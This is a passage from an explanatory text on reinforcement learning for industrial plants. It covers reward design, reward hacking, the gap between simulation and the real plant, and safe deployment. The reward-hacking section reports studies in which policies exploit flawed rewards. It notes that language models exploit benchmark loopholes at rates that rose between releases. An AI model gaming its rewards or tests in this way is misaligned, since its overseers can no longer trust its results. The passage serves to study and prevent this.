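and raise λ (lambda) while the policy exceeds the limit, or lower it when there is room to spare. In the example, λ would settle at €5 per kelvin for any average limit between 1 and 3 K, because moving from B to A costs €10 and removes 2 K of shortfall. This is useful information for the manager who sets the limit. Tightening it from 2.5 K to 2 K would cost €2.50 a day.

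Designers can also rank the goals and satisfy the most important one before considering the next. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues describe one such driving system, which puts correct lane changes and safety ahead of comfort. It needs no weights, but someone has to set by hand the threshold at which each goal counts as satisfied, and no two goals can be equally important. They prefer "rulebooks", which rank rules by priority and don't need the thresholds. People still have to supply at least part of the ranking, or the data to learn it from.

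### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for reward functions. The examples in the table are invented and refer to a factory heating network.

| Check | Question for the designer | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of working as well as for results? | A bonus for a full tank, even before a holiday |
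| Mismatched preferences | Would people rank two courses of events differently? | A frozen hall scores better than a high gas bill |
| Undesired risk tolerance | What chance of failure does the reward make worthwhile? | Saving €5 outweighs a one-in-ten chance of stopping production |
| Learnable loopholes | Does some undesirable behaviour earn extra reward? | The policy heats only the halls that have sensors |
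| Missing attributes | Does an outcome that matters have no term? | Nothing counts boiler starts |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | Fuel spending appears alone and again within total costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designer adjust the reward until the policy looked good? | A higher penalty for cold halls after each bad training run |
| Incomplete specification | Is part of the problem missing from the written description? | A report gives the weights but omits the discount factor |

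Failing any of the first four checks reveals a flaw in the reward. The other four are warnings that call for a closer look.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on RL for self-driving cars, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten of them in detail. They judged that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to a good result. Shaping is tempting because the real reward for a drive comes mostly at the end, and a policy learns faster with intermediate rewards. But these can encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, one publication's reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards studied in detail came with such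 a guarantee.

They could calculate total rewards for nine of the ten publications. In seven of those nine, a car that drives halfway to its destination and then crashes gets a higher total reward than a car that stays parked.

They then asked how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds. The break-even point is where

total for parking = p × total for success + (1 − p) × total for crashing

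Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car earns 10 points for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −10 in total for a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when half the trips end in a crash. At that rate the car covers 15 km per crash, 10 km on a successful trip and 5 km on a failed one, so driving scores better than parking whenever crashes are more than 15 km apart on average. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the designer would have to set the total for a crashed trip at about −1,000,000.

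None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a teenager would have scored higher by driving than by staying parked. The teenagers' crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine publications was about a racing game, where road safety is irrelevant, but a factor of 2,000 is large enough that these caveats don't weaken the result much.

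One reason to keep crash penalties small is that an untrained policy crashes constantly. If it loses a million points each time, it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy gets better. They also asked researchers how they had chosen their rewards. All eight teams that answered had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the policy behaved acceptably. A weight chosen this way reflects what helped one algorithm learn in one simulator, so there is no reason to expect it to match the risk that the public or a plant's owner would accept.

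The method is quite easy to apply to industrial plants. A safe shutdown replaces the parked car, and an engineer can calculate whether the reward ranks shutting down above continuing to run with a serious chance of an accident. Loopholes in the reward are harder to rule out. Abouelazm and colleagues object that nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour somewhere in a domain as complex as driving.

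### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. Knox and colleagues find the term unfair, since the algorithm has correctly optimised a flawed formula. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases caused by a flawed reward from those caused by a bug or missing rule in the training environment, but says the boundary is fuzzy.

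Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine deliberately imperfect rewards, or proxies, across four simulators covering road traffic, COVID policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained policies on each proxy and scored them on the "true" reward that the proxy was meant to stand for. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a goal by the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area.

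In one traffic simulation, a policy controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the policy was trained on a proxy, high average speed across all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. This raised the average speed because the motorway traffic didn't have to slow down, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

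Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as the policies became more capable. In four of these, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have found nothing wrong. This makes trial-and-error design look even riskier, because a reward that works well with a small network or a short training run may fail with a larger or longer one.

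The proportion of five in nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail, because the researchers built the flaws in. One of the five failures is also debatable. The insulin policy reduced the patient's medical risk, which is what it was rewarded for. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the policy used more insulin, and they had defined the true goal as the lowest expected cost to a patient with little money. A doctor might well have chosen reducing medical risk as the goal.

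The researchers also tested whether software could spot the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, when guessing would score 50%.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approached the problem mathematically. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its return under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

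J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards form a hackable pair if they rank two policies in opposite orders. In the heating example, suppose a kelvin of shortfall costs the factory €6 a day but the designer writes €4 into the reward. The written reward then ranks B first and the true reward ranks A first, so the pair is hackable.

Leaving something out doesn't always cause this. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two outcomes the wrong way round, although it sometimes gives equal scores to outcomes the owner values differently. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two. An omission is harmless here as long as the omitted rooms together matter no more than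 any single room included.

This kind of safety disappears when the choice of policies is wide. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, two reward functions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. If the true price is €6 and the designer writes €5.90, the reward will generally rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. With only A and B to choose from, the same error is harmless. A short list of permitted policies therefore makes an imperfect reward safer, although it may exclude the best policy.

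The definition is very strict, as its authors acknowledge. It counts disagreements between the proxy and the true reward even when they amount to a few cents or concern policies that training would never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, hacking means that the policy that is best under the proxy does worse on the true reward than a chosen reference policy. In a plant, the obvious reference is the controller already in use. A plant manager can act on this definition, because applying it means checking whether the factory would be better off keeping that controller.

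Recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for moving forward. The researchers added a sensor fault that gave a large bonus whenever the robot hit the ground hard at speed. A standard RL algorithm that received the bonus ended with a lower true return than one that didn't. If the reward in a plant depends on instrument readings, a faulty instrument could distort it in the same way, and training on live data would then reinforce the wrong behaviour.

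Most of the current evidence comes from language models that write code or use software tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that these models exploited loopholes in 0% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that, on five sets of tests, the rate generally rose from one release to the next among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These systems differ greatly from a boiler controller, but the results fit Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable optimisers can exploit a flawed objective more. The models that scored 0% suggest that exploiting loopholes isn't inevitable.

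### Can a system learn its objective from people?

If people can't write down what they want, an algorithm might be able to infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain how experts behave. This is attractive because a plant has years of operator actions on record, but those records may not be enough to determine the objective. If operators always choose something like policy A over policy B, the algorithm can infer that they value a kelvin at €5 a day or more, but not whether they value it at €6 or €60. It is also hard to distinguish preference from habit, and the records contain few of the unusual situations in which the objective matters most. Abouelazm and colleagues add that the method takes a lot of computing power and needs varied data to work in new situations.

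Learning from preferences lets the designer choose the questions. People look at two stretches of behaviour and say which they like better, and the algorithm fits a reward model to their answers. It typically assumes that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(G_B − G_A))

where G_A and G_B are the total rewards that the model assigns to each. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 points for A gives 88%. Most people find comparisons much easier than naming a price. An operator who compares policies with various costs and shortfalls will gradually narrow down the weight.

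A policy can also exploit a learned reward. Pan and colleagues cite a case in the video game Pong where the policy learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models for language by giving them pairs of answers, one sound and one built to exploit the model's weaknesses. On average, the models picked the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. These results are for text. A reward model with three or four physical quantities as inputs might well be more robust, but that would need to be tested.

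Inverse reward design starts from an existing reward function. The system treats the function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and remains uncertain about everything else. If the designer never considered a frozen sensor, for instance, the system would not take the function literally when a sensor froze, and could act cautiously. This addresses unstated goals more directly than the other methods do, but the evidence for it is slight. The demonstration that Pan and colleagues mention used a simulated navigation task on a 10-by-10 grid.

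Knox and colleagues raise two objections to all three methods. The methods traditionally learn only how much weight to give each quantity, so people still have to list the quantities that matter. Neural networks can remove this restriction, but then it's hard to know whether the learned reward is right, because checking it requires the objective that nobody could write down. The eight sanity checks can catch some errors.

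Language models can also write reward functions as program code. Eureka, a research system from 2023, had a language model propose several rewards, trained a policy on each in simulation, and returned the results to the model so that it could improve its proposals. Its rewards beat those written by experts on most of the simulated robot tasks in the study. But Eureka ranked the proposals by a measure of success that people had supplied, such as how far the robot had moved. This method helps when people know what success is but struggle to find a reward that trains the system to achieve it. In the heating network, people have yet to agree on what success is. A language model could still help there by listing goals that the designer may have forgotten, since its training data includes text about boiler wear and holiday shutdowns.

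None of these methods has strong evidence for its use in industrial control. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a safe setting, then validating the policy before deployment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to record measures of actual task performance separately from the reward. For a heating network, these would include boiler starts, complaints and the hours each hall spent below its minimum temperature. If the reward improves while these get worse, the objective is wrong. This precaution would have exposed the stationary car on the slip road, but it can't reveal a problem that nobody measures.

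### What reinforcement learning adds

A control engineer might reply that none of this is new. Plants have run on explicit objectives for decades, because MPC can't work without one. A typical MPC objective adds up, over the coming minutes or hours,

q × (reading − setpoint)² + r × (change in valve position)²

and someone has to choose q and r. Knox and colleagues agree that designing a reward is equivalent to designing a cost function for conventional control. An MPC system that minimises euros instead of distance from a setpoint runs into the same conflicts and missing prices as the heating network.

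Model predictive control (MPC) also needs an objective, but usually a narrower one than reinforcement learning (RL) does. The MPC objective is usually to keep a few quantities near setpoints that people or a higher layer of software have already chosen, within limits that engineers state separately. People or that software have therefore made many of the difficult trade-offs before the controller starts. RL is most attractive for the larger task of deciding what to run and when, so its objective has to include more of the plant's priorities.

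Correcting a weight also takes longer with RL than with MPC. An engineer who finds an MPC weight too low can change it, and the next calculation will use the new value. A standard RL policy has the old weights built into its network and needs retraining. Multi-objective RL can reduce this problem by preparing policies for many different weightings in advance, though someone still has to choose a weighting before the controller can run. Knox and colleagues consider the method a good fit for goals whose value changes over time, such as saving fuel when prices fluctuate.

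In RL, the discount factor also makes time part of the objective, which is easy to overlook. In the earlier heating example, a euro saved in six hours counted for 79 cents. If an engineer shortens the interval between decisions from 15 minutes to three and leaves the discount factor at 0.99, the same euro counts for only 30 cents, because six hours now contain 120 steps instead of 24. The reward is unchanged, but the controller now gains much less by storing heat for later. Lademann and colleagues advise making the objective cover at least the daily cycle of electricity prices and preferably the weekly pattern of demand, but uncertain forecasts are a reason to give the near future more weight.

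When a learned controller performs badly, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is the objective or the training. Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025), in *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, built a simulated recycling plant in which a controller sorts waste and decides when to press it into bales. Every RL controller they trained earned less reward than a simple set of hand-written rules. Since the rules scored better on the same objective, the immediate problem was that training had not found a good policy. If a learned controller had outscored the rules and the plant's operators had still disliked the result, the objective would have been the more likely cause.

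Finally, an RL algorithm tries an enormous number of actions during training and reinforces those that earn a high reward, so it can end up exploiting errors in its simulator. MPC can exploit errors in its model too, but it looks only a limited time ahead and corrects itself with fresh measurements at every step. Pan and colleagues rewarded policies in a video game for keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible. Some policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could collect the reward indefinitely. A plant simulator can contain similar errors. If its hot-water tank never loses heat, a policy can learn to fill the tank days in advance, even if the reward function is perfect.

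## Why do systems trained in simulation do worse on the real plant?

A policy trained on a simulated hot-water tank that never cools will waste fuel when it runs a real tank. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in its training simulator and on the real system. Training on the plant itself would avoid the gap, but a plant is a bad place for the trial and error that reinforcement learning (RL) needs.

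Training an algorithm on the real plant would take too long. A heating network that makes one decision every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 a year, so an algorithm that needed a million decisions would take more than 28 years. Many of the early decisions would be bad, leaving halls cold or spoiling batches, whereas mistakes in a simulator only use up computing time. Bloor and colleagues add that plants must typically stay within their limits at every step, during training as well as afterwards.

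### Where simulators go wrong

A simulator is a set of equations that someone has chosen and fitted. According to Borghesan and colleagues, engineers can't always model a process plant accurately, and its dynamic responses (how it moves from one state to another) are especially hard to capture. A new plant has no operating history to fit the equations to, so its owner may have to pay for long test campaigns during commissioning.

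Simulations can leave out some of the plant's control software. When a supervisory controller switches a boiler on, the boiler's own controller may run a fan first, wait for a pump and then raise the output slowly. Lademann and colleagues, who built a simulator of the Darmstadt heating network, report that manufacturers often don't provide details of this local logic. A policy trained without the delay learns to switch the boiler on too late.

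A simulator can also report the temperature at every point in a tank, whereas a real tank has only a few sensors. The Darmstadt tanks have three each. Hot water floats on cold water, and the boundary between them can lie anywhere between two sensors. In a 9 m³ tank with evenly spaced sensors, that leaves about 3 m³ of water that could be hot or cold. If the two layers differ by 30 °C, the amount of stored heat is uncertain by roughly 100 kWh. Lademann and colleagues note that most industrial systems have fewer sensors than theirs.

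Even a good simulator goes out of date as boilers lose efficiency, companies add equipment, and suppliers change their tariffs. Each change may require engineers to update the simulator, search again for good training settings, and retrain the policy. Adding detail to the simulator can also slow training. A model that combines slow heating with sudden switching can take a long time to run, and RL training requires running it many times.

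Simulators are weakest in abnormal situations. Borghesan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that widely used simulation packages had very limited capabilities for such scenarios. Some faults, such as a frozen sensor, are easy to add. A pump that is sucking in gas or a column that has lost its steam supply is much harder to simulate, because the usual equations may no longer apply. If a simulator can't produce an upset, engineers can't use it to train a policy to handle that upset or to test whether the policy would.

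Borghesan and colleagues point out that in a partly autonomous plant, where software runs one unit and people run the neighbouring units, a realistic test also has to include the decisions those people would make.

### How small errors add up

A simulator can be almost right at every step and still be badly wrong about the long-run value of a policy. The simulation lemma, a standard result in RL theory, puts a limit on this error. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the simulator has them right, so it can only be wrong about what happens next. Let ε be the largest total-variation distance between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the plant's. An ε of 0.001 means that, for any event at the next step, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Then for every policy

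|value on the plant − value in the simulator| ≤ γε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0001 = 9.9. An error of a tenth of a percentage point per step can therefore distort the total by almost 10%.

The formula sums the simulator's worst-case errors over all steps. At each step, the simulator assigns at most 0.001 of the probability to the wrong outcomes. In the worst case, that probability belongs to a future worth 100, but the simulator assigns it to a future worth nothing. After one step of discounting, the error is 0.99 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.099. The same error can recur at every later step, so the discounted total can be 100 times as large, or 9.9.

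Textbooks and papers state the lemma in different units. Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) uses a distance that is twice the total variation, so its formula has an extra 2 in the denominator and gives the same 9.9. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) allows negative rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the bound doubles to 19.8, but the range of possible values also doubles.

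Lobel and Parr also show that the classic formula overstates the danger when ε is large, because it lets the simulator misplace the same probability more than once. They derive the smallest bound that always holds:

1 ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − ε))

The table applies both formulas with γ = 0.99.

| Error per step (ε) | Classic bound, out of 100 | Lobel and Parr's bound, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
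| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.005 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 198 (impossible) | 66.4 |

These are worst cases, but Lobel and Parr prove that theirs is attainable, using an example with only two states. In plant terms, the simulated plant earns 1 at every step and never stops, while the real plant is identical except that it trips with a probability of 0.001 per step and never restarts. The simulator predicts a return of 100, and the real plant delivers 91. Plants in practice do restart, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical error should be much smaller. The example is still uncomfortable for process engineers, because the worst thing a simulator can omit is a rare event with lasting consequences.

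The bound limits how much one policy's performance can differ between the simulator and the real plant. A company would rather know how much worse its policy is than the best one available, and that gap can be twice as large. If the simulator undervalues the best policy by 9.9 and overvalues another by 9.9, training can select the second policy even though it performs up to 19.8 worse on the plant.

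Planning far ahead makes all of this worse. With γ = 0.9, the same ε gives a bound of 0.09 out of 10, or less than 1%. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this is why some researchers run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time. Such short runs are little help with a heat store, which is meant to carry heat from night to morning, because ten 15-minute steps cover only two and a half hours.

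### Why training finds the errors

Training in a simulator favours policies whose costs the simulator underestimates. Suppose 100 policies would each cost €100 a day on the real plant, and the simulator misjudges each cost at random by up to €5 in either direction. The simulator is right on average, so a policy picked at random would be as likely to cost less than predicted as more. But training selects the policy that looks cheapest, which will appear to cost about €95 a day and actually cost nearly €5 more.

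RL compares far more than 100 policies and can steer towards the states where the simulator is too generous. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average accuracy is therefore the wrong target for a learned simulator. A model can be 99% accurate overall and fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. They propose to choose the simulator that minimises

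the largest value, over all policies, of |value on the plant − value in the simulator|

In practice, one algorithm searches for the policy on which the simulator is most wrong, and another corrects the simulator for that policy. The search is an RL problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step. Dann and colleagues report that the method cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for decisions.

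Their argument also implies that a simulator can leave out any detail that affects no policy's reward, however visible that detail is. In industry, the corrections would be hard to collect. They require real data from the conditions where the simulator is most wrong, and an operator may have good reasons never to run the plant under them. Dann and colleagues tested the method on continuous-control tasks, which carry no risk to a real plant.

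### The Darmstadt heating network

The best-documented industrial example of the gap is the Darmstadt heating network. Lademann and colleagues analyse a trial in which an RL policy, trained only in simulation, took over supervisory control from hand-written rules. Every three minutes, the policy switched each heat source off or to one of two fixed settings, and selected whether to charge the tank, discharge it or leave it idle. The plant's local controllers still controlled the pumps and valves, and the old rules took over whenever a storage temperature left its permitted range.

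The simulator was fairly detailed, with models of the components and control logic, and engineers had calibrated it with measurements from the plant. In a two-day check, the simulated totals differed from the measured ones by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas.

| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | RL, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | RL, 3 real days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
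| Supply temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time, as a measure of wear (h; longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Sum of rewards (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, RL cut the operating cost by 18% and kept the water slightly warmer. On the real network, it cost about 4% more to run than the rules, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. Only its emissions were still lower. It did run stably, which is an achievement for a policy that had never controlled real equipment.

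The policy behaved similarly in both settings. It kept the storage tank permanently active, switching often between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. It didn't exploit changes in the electricity price, although doing so was one of the main reasons for having a tank. Lademann and colleagues offer three connected explanations: the policy received no forecasts, the reward may have given too little weight to delayed savings, and the discount factor reduced the weight of those savings further.

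None of these explains why the results got worse on the real plant, since all three applied in the simulator too. Lademann and colleagues point to the simulator itself. Several parameters had drifted to the edge of their permitted ranges during calibration, which often happens when a parameter is compensating for an error elsewhere. The researchers suspect either a remaining mismatch or measurement errors.

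The calibration figures can also hide errors in the simulator. It might predict two days of gas use almost correctly and still get the water temperature at six in the morning wrong, because errors at different hours cancel in the total. A policy that constantly charges and discharges the tank also depends heavily on how the simulator models the layers of hot and cold water. If real switching mixes the layers more than simulated switching does, the delivered water would be cooler than the simulator predicted. This would fit the results, but the trial did not test it.

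The three-day test on the real plant provides limited evidence. It contains 1,440 decisions, compared with 43,200 in the simulated test, and can't include both a full working week and a weekend. Lademann and colleagues controlled the heat demand and the factory's electricity use, but they could not give both controllers the same starting temperatures. If a tank starts full, the cost of the heat already in it isn't counted in that run. They use normalised measures such as cost per kilowatt-hour to make the runs comparable, which probably reduces the problem without removing it.

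The starting state might account for the cost difference, which is only 0.3 ct, but it is less likely to explain the temperature result. If the shortfall is an average over the three days, a cold start could explain the extra 2.4 K only if it left the water about 29 K colder for six hours. The rules fell short by 1.1 K in both settings, so the real plant was not simply harder to heat. One trial on one network isn't enough to show how large the gap is elsewhere, and Lademann and colleagues expect further problems in factories that have to earn money.

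Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik (2026), who deployed reinforcement learning in a real district heating system, write in *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control* that most studies rely on simulations or short trials.

### When the factory can't carry out the decision

In a factory that makes parts, the gap between simulation and plant may lie in how the software's decisions reach the machines, rather than in the physics, which was the doubtful part in Darmstadt. A dispatching policy decides which waiting job a machine should take next. In training, it receives the true state of the whole factory, and every permitted choice takes effect.

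*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) describes how information about jobs and machines in a real factory comes from several computer systems at different times. A job may look ready when its quality check has just failed, or it may be physically at the machine before the order system has released it. People also override decisions. The records often show only a generic disturbance, so nobody can tell whether the policy chose badly or the factory prevented a good choice.

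The proposed remedy is a layer of software between the policy and the factory. When a machine becomes idle, the layer takes a consistent snapshot of the factory's state and gives the policy only jobs that are physically ready and formally released. If an important update arrives before the decision takes effect, the layer cancels the decision and starts again. It then keeps separate records of the policy's choice, the order system's response, the machine's action and any human intervention.

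Hoss and Klarmann tested this in a simulation of a single machine, with information arriving after a short, medium or long delay. With short delays, the layer reduced weighted lateness, which counts late jobs according to their priority, from 12.1 to 1.1. With medium delays, lateness fell from 11.2 to 6.4 and invalid decisions per run fell from about 62 to 49, while the number of finished jobs stayed the same. With long delays, lateness barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.1, because the information arrived after the machine had started.

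The experiment used two hand-written dispatching rules and no RL, so the improvement can be attributed to the software layer rather than to a better policy. How much of the gap the layer would close for a learned policy in a real factory remains unknown. The experiment does show that late information can lead to a bad decision no matter who or what makes it, and extra training can't reveal a failed quality check that the system hasn't yet reported.

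A similar problem occurs in home heating, where *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) lists the mismatch between a controller's actions and their practical implementation among its main lessons.

### Calibrating the simulator

The most direct remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Engineers run the plant, record what happens, and adjust uncertain parameters such as heat losses until the simulator reproduces the record. This can work quite well. *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, describes an earlier calibration of the Darmstadt network that left errors of 13.3% for electricity and 11.6% for gas over 24 hours. The later errors of 6% and 5% are about half as large, although the two checks covered different periods.

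Engineers usually have data only from the controller already in use. The earlier Darmstadt check, for example, ran the conventional controller on both the plant and the simulator. A good match then shows that the simulator is accurate for the states this controller visits, but a new policy may visit others. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this difference. Its error bound has one term for the model's inaccuracy on the recorded data and another that grows as the new policy departs from the one that produced the data.

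### Domain randomisation, and why robots do better

Engineers can train a policy on many values of each parameter instead of looking for the one correct value. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new parameter values at the start of each training run. In a simulated heating network, the tank might lose between 1% and 5% of its heat per day, and a boiler might take between two and ten minutes to start. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return across these versions of the plant. If the real plant resembles one of them, the policy has already been trained on similar conditions.

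If the ranges are too narrow, the real plant may lie outside them, but if they are too wide, the policy has to allow for plants that don't exist, for example by keeping the tank fuller than necessary. A policy with a memory can avoid some of this caution by using recent measurements to work out which version of the plant it is controlling. Bloor and colleagues describe such a system, which was trained on a wide variety of simulated processes and tunes conventional controllers on processes it has not seen before.

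Randomisation can only vary what the simulator contains. For example, an engineer can randomise a boiler's starting delay, but not an interlock that nobody knows about. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty within a known model from uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure.

The best evidence that varying the simulation during training works comes from robotics. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to requested positions, while varying friction, weights, sizes and delays. On the real hand, the policy completed a median of 13 turns before it failed, compared with zero for a policy trained without the variation. Training with the variation took roughly 100 years of simulated experience instead of three.

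Later robots combine randomisation with calibration. In 2023, a team at the University of Zurich reported that its drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. The team had measured how real flights differed from simulated ones, added those differences to the simulator and continued training. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich presented a four-legged robot that plays badminton with people. They used data from the real robot's cameras to give the simulated robot realistic vision errors.

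Transfer from simulation has gone better for robots than for heating a factory because a robot is a compact machine whose mechanics engineers know well, and its makers can test it hundreds of times in a week. If a robot hand drops a block, someone can put it back and repeat the test. A process plant is usually the only one of its kind, its chemistry and piping are harder to model, and a single test may take days. A plant also has to be more reliable. Thirteen successes followed by a failure was an impressive result for a robot hand, but it would be a disaster for a reactor. The robot results show that a policy can cross the gap between simulation and reality when its developers can measure that gap and try again, which is difficult in a plant.

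### Learning from old plant data

Offline RL trains a policy without exploration, using a fixed set of records that each contain a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Many plants have years of such records, and because the data come from the real equipment, training may not need a simulator.

The main danger is that the algorithm will overestimate the value of an action that the records don't contain. Suppose operators have always run a boiler at between 40% and 70% of its capacity. The algorithm has to extrapolate to estimate the value of running it at 100%. If that estimate is too high, the policy will choose 100%, and no new data will arrive to correct the error. Conservative Q-learning, a common remedy, lowers the estimated value of actions absent from the records. This keeps the policy close to what operators have already done, which is safer but limits how much it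 can improve on them.

Checking the finished policy is just as awkward. The basic method takes recorded periods and weights each one by how likely the new policy would have been to act in the same way:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the recorded action ÷ old policy's probability of it)

Most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning that they always respond to the same state with the same action. Bloor and colleagues point out that if a deterministic new policy disagrees with the old one at a single step, its probability of taking the recorded action is zero, so the formula gives the whole period a weight of zero. With 96 decisions a day, one disagreement is enough to discard the day. The method can therefore evaluate a new policy only on periods when it would have made all the same decisions as the old one. It also assumes that the plant hasn't changed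 since the data were recorded, although plants age.

Some cases are encouraging. Bloor and colleagues report that researchers trained a policy on the behaviour of a conventional controller, then used it to regulate acidity in real open photobioreactors, which grow algae. The researchers adjusted the policy daily during operation, and it tracked its target better with less control effort. Another group trained a policy on factory data, without a simulator, to keep rolled steel strip flat. Lademann and colleagues also plan to try offline RL in Darmstadt.

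However, as with the frozen sensor, old records contain few examples of abnormal situations. They also may not distinguish bad decisions from good ones that the factory couldn't carry out, as Hoss and Klarmann found in dispatching. The algorithm will then learn the wrong lesson from both.

### Learning on the plant

The last option is to let the policy continue learning after deployment. Training on the plant from scratch is impractical, but a policy that already works reasonably well needs far less experience. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage method for bioprocesses. The policy first trains extensively on an approximate model, then adapts to the true process from one batch to the next. This method outperformed nonlinear MPC because it coped better with uncertainty and errors in the model.

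The field comparison in residential heating is less favourable to RL. RL reduced the engineering effort, but MPC did better once the researchers adjusted the energy savings for comfort. They also found it difficult to start the learned controller safely and to maintain the integrity of its learning in a live environment, even though mistakes do much less harm in a house than in a chemical plant.

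Continued learning is most useful against slow changes, such as a boiler gradually losing efficiency, because new data arrives daily and small corrections are enough. It helps little with a power failure that happens once in five years, because the policy would have to learn from a single example, during the event, while the real plant is at risk. Lademann and colleagues consider online learning feasible in Darmstadt, but only with methods that explore safely and learn from little data. Until such methods are available, a fallback controller or an operator has to handle whatever the simulator left out.

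## How do engineers put a learned controller into live operation safely?

Engineers usually give a learned controller authority in stages. At first it only advises the operators. Later it may adjust setpoints within fixed limits, while conventional equipment can override it or shut the plant down.

### Nine challenges

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine difficulties that reinforcement learning faces outside the laboratory. It found plenty of research on each one but little on all of them together. A follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), added most of these difficulties to simulated robot tasks. Two of the leading algorithms of the time failed quickly when several difficulties were combined, even though each one was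 mild.

The table gives each challenge an example from a plant and the measures that help most.

| Challenge | Example in a plant | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from fixed logs | The records show only what the old controller did | Checks on past data, then an advice-only stage |
| Learning from few samples | One decision every five minutes gives 288 a day | Training in a simulator first |
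| Many inputs and actions | Dozens of sensors and setpoints | Action masks; a short list of setpoints |
| Safety constraints | A maximum pressure | Masks, safety filters, fallback controller, independent shutdown |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Pipes foul and sensors drift | Monitoring and retraining |
| Unclear or conflicting goals | Cost against product quality | Limits agreed with operators; a separate record for each goal |
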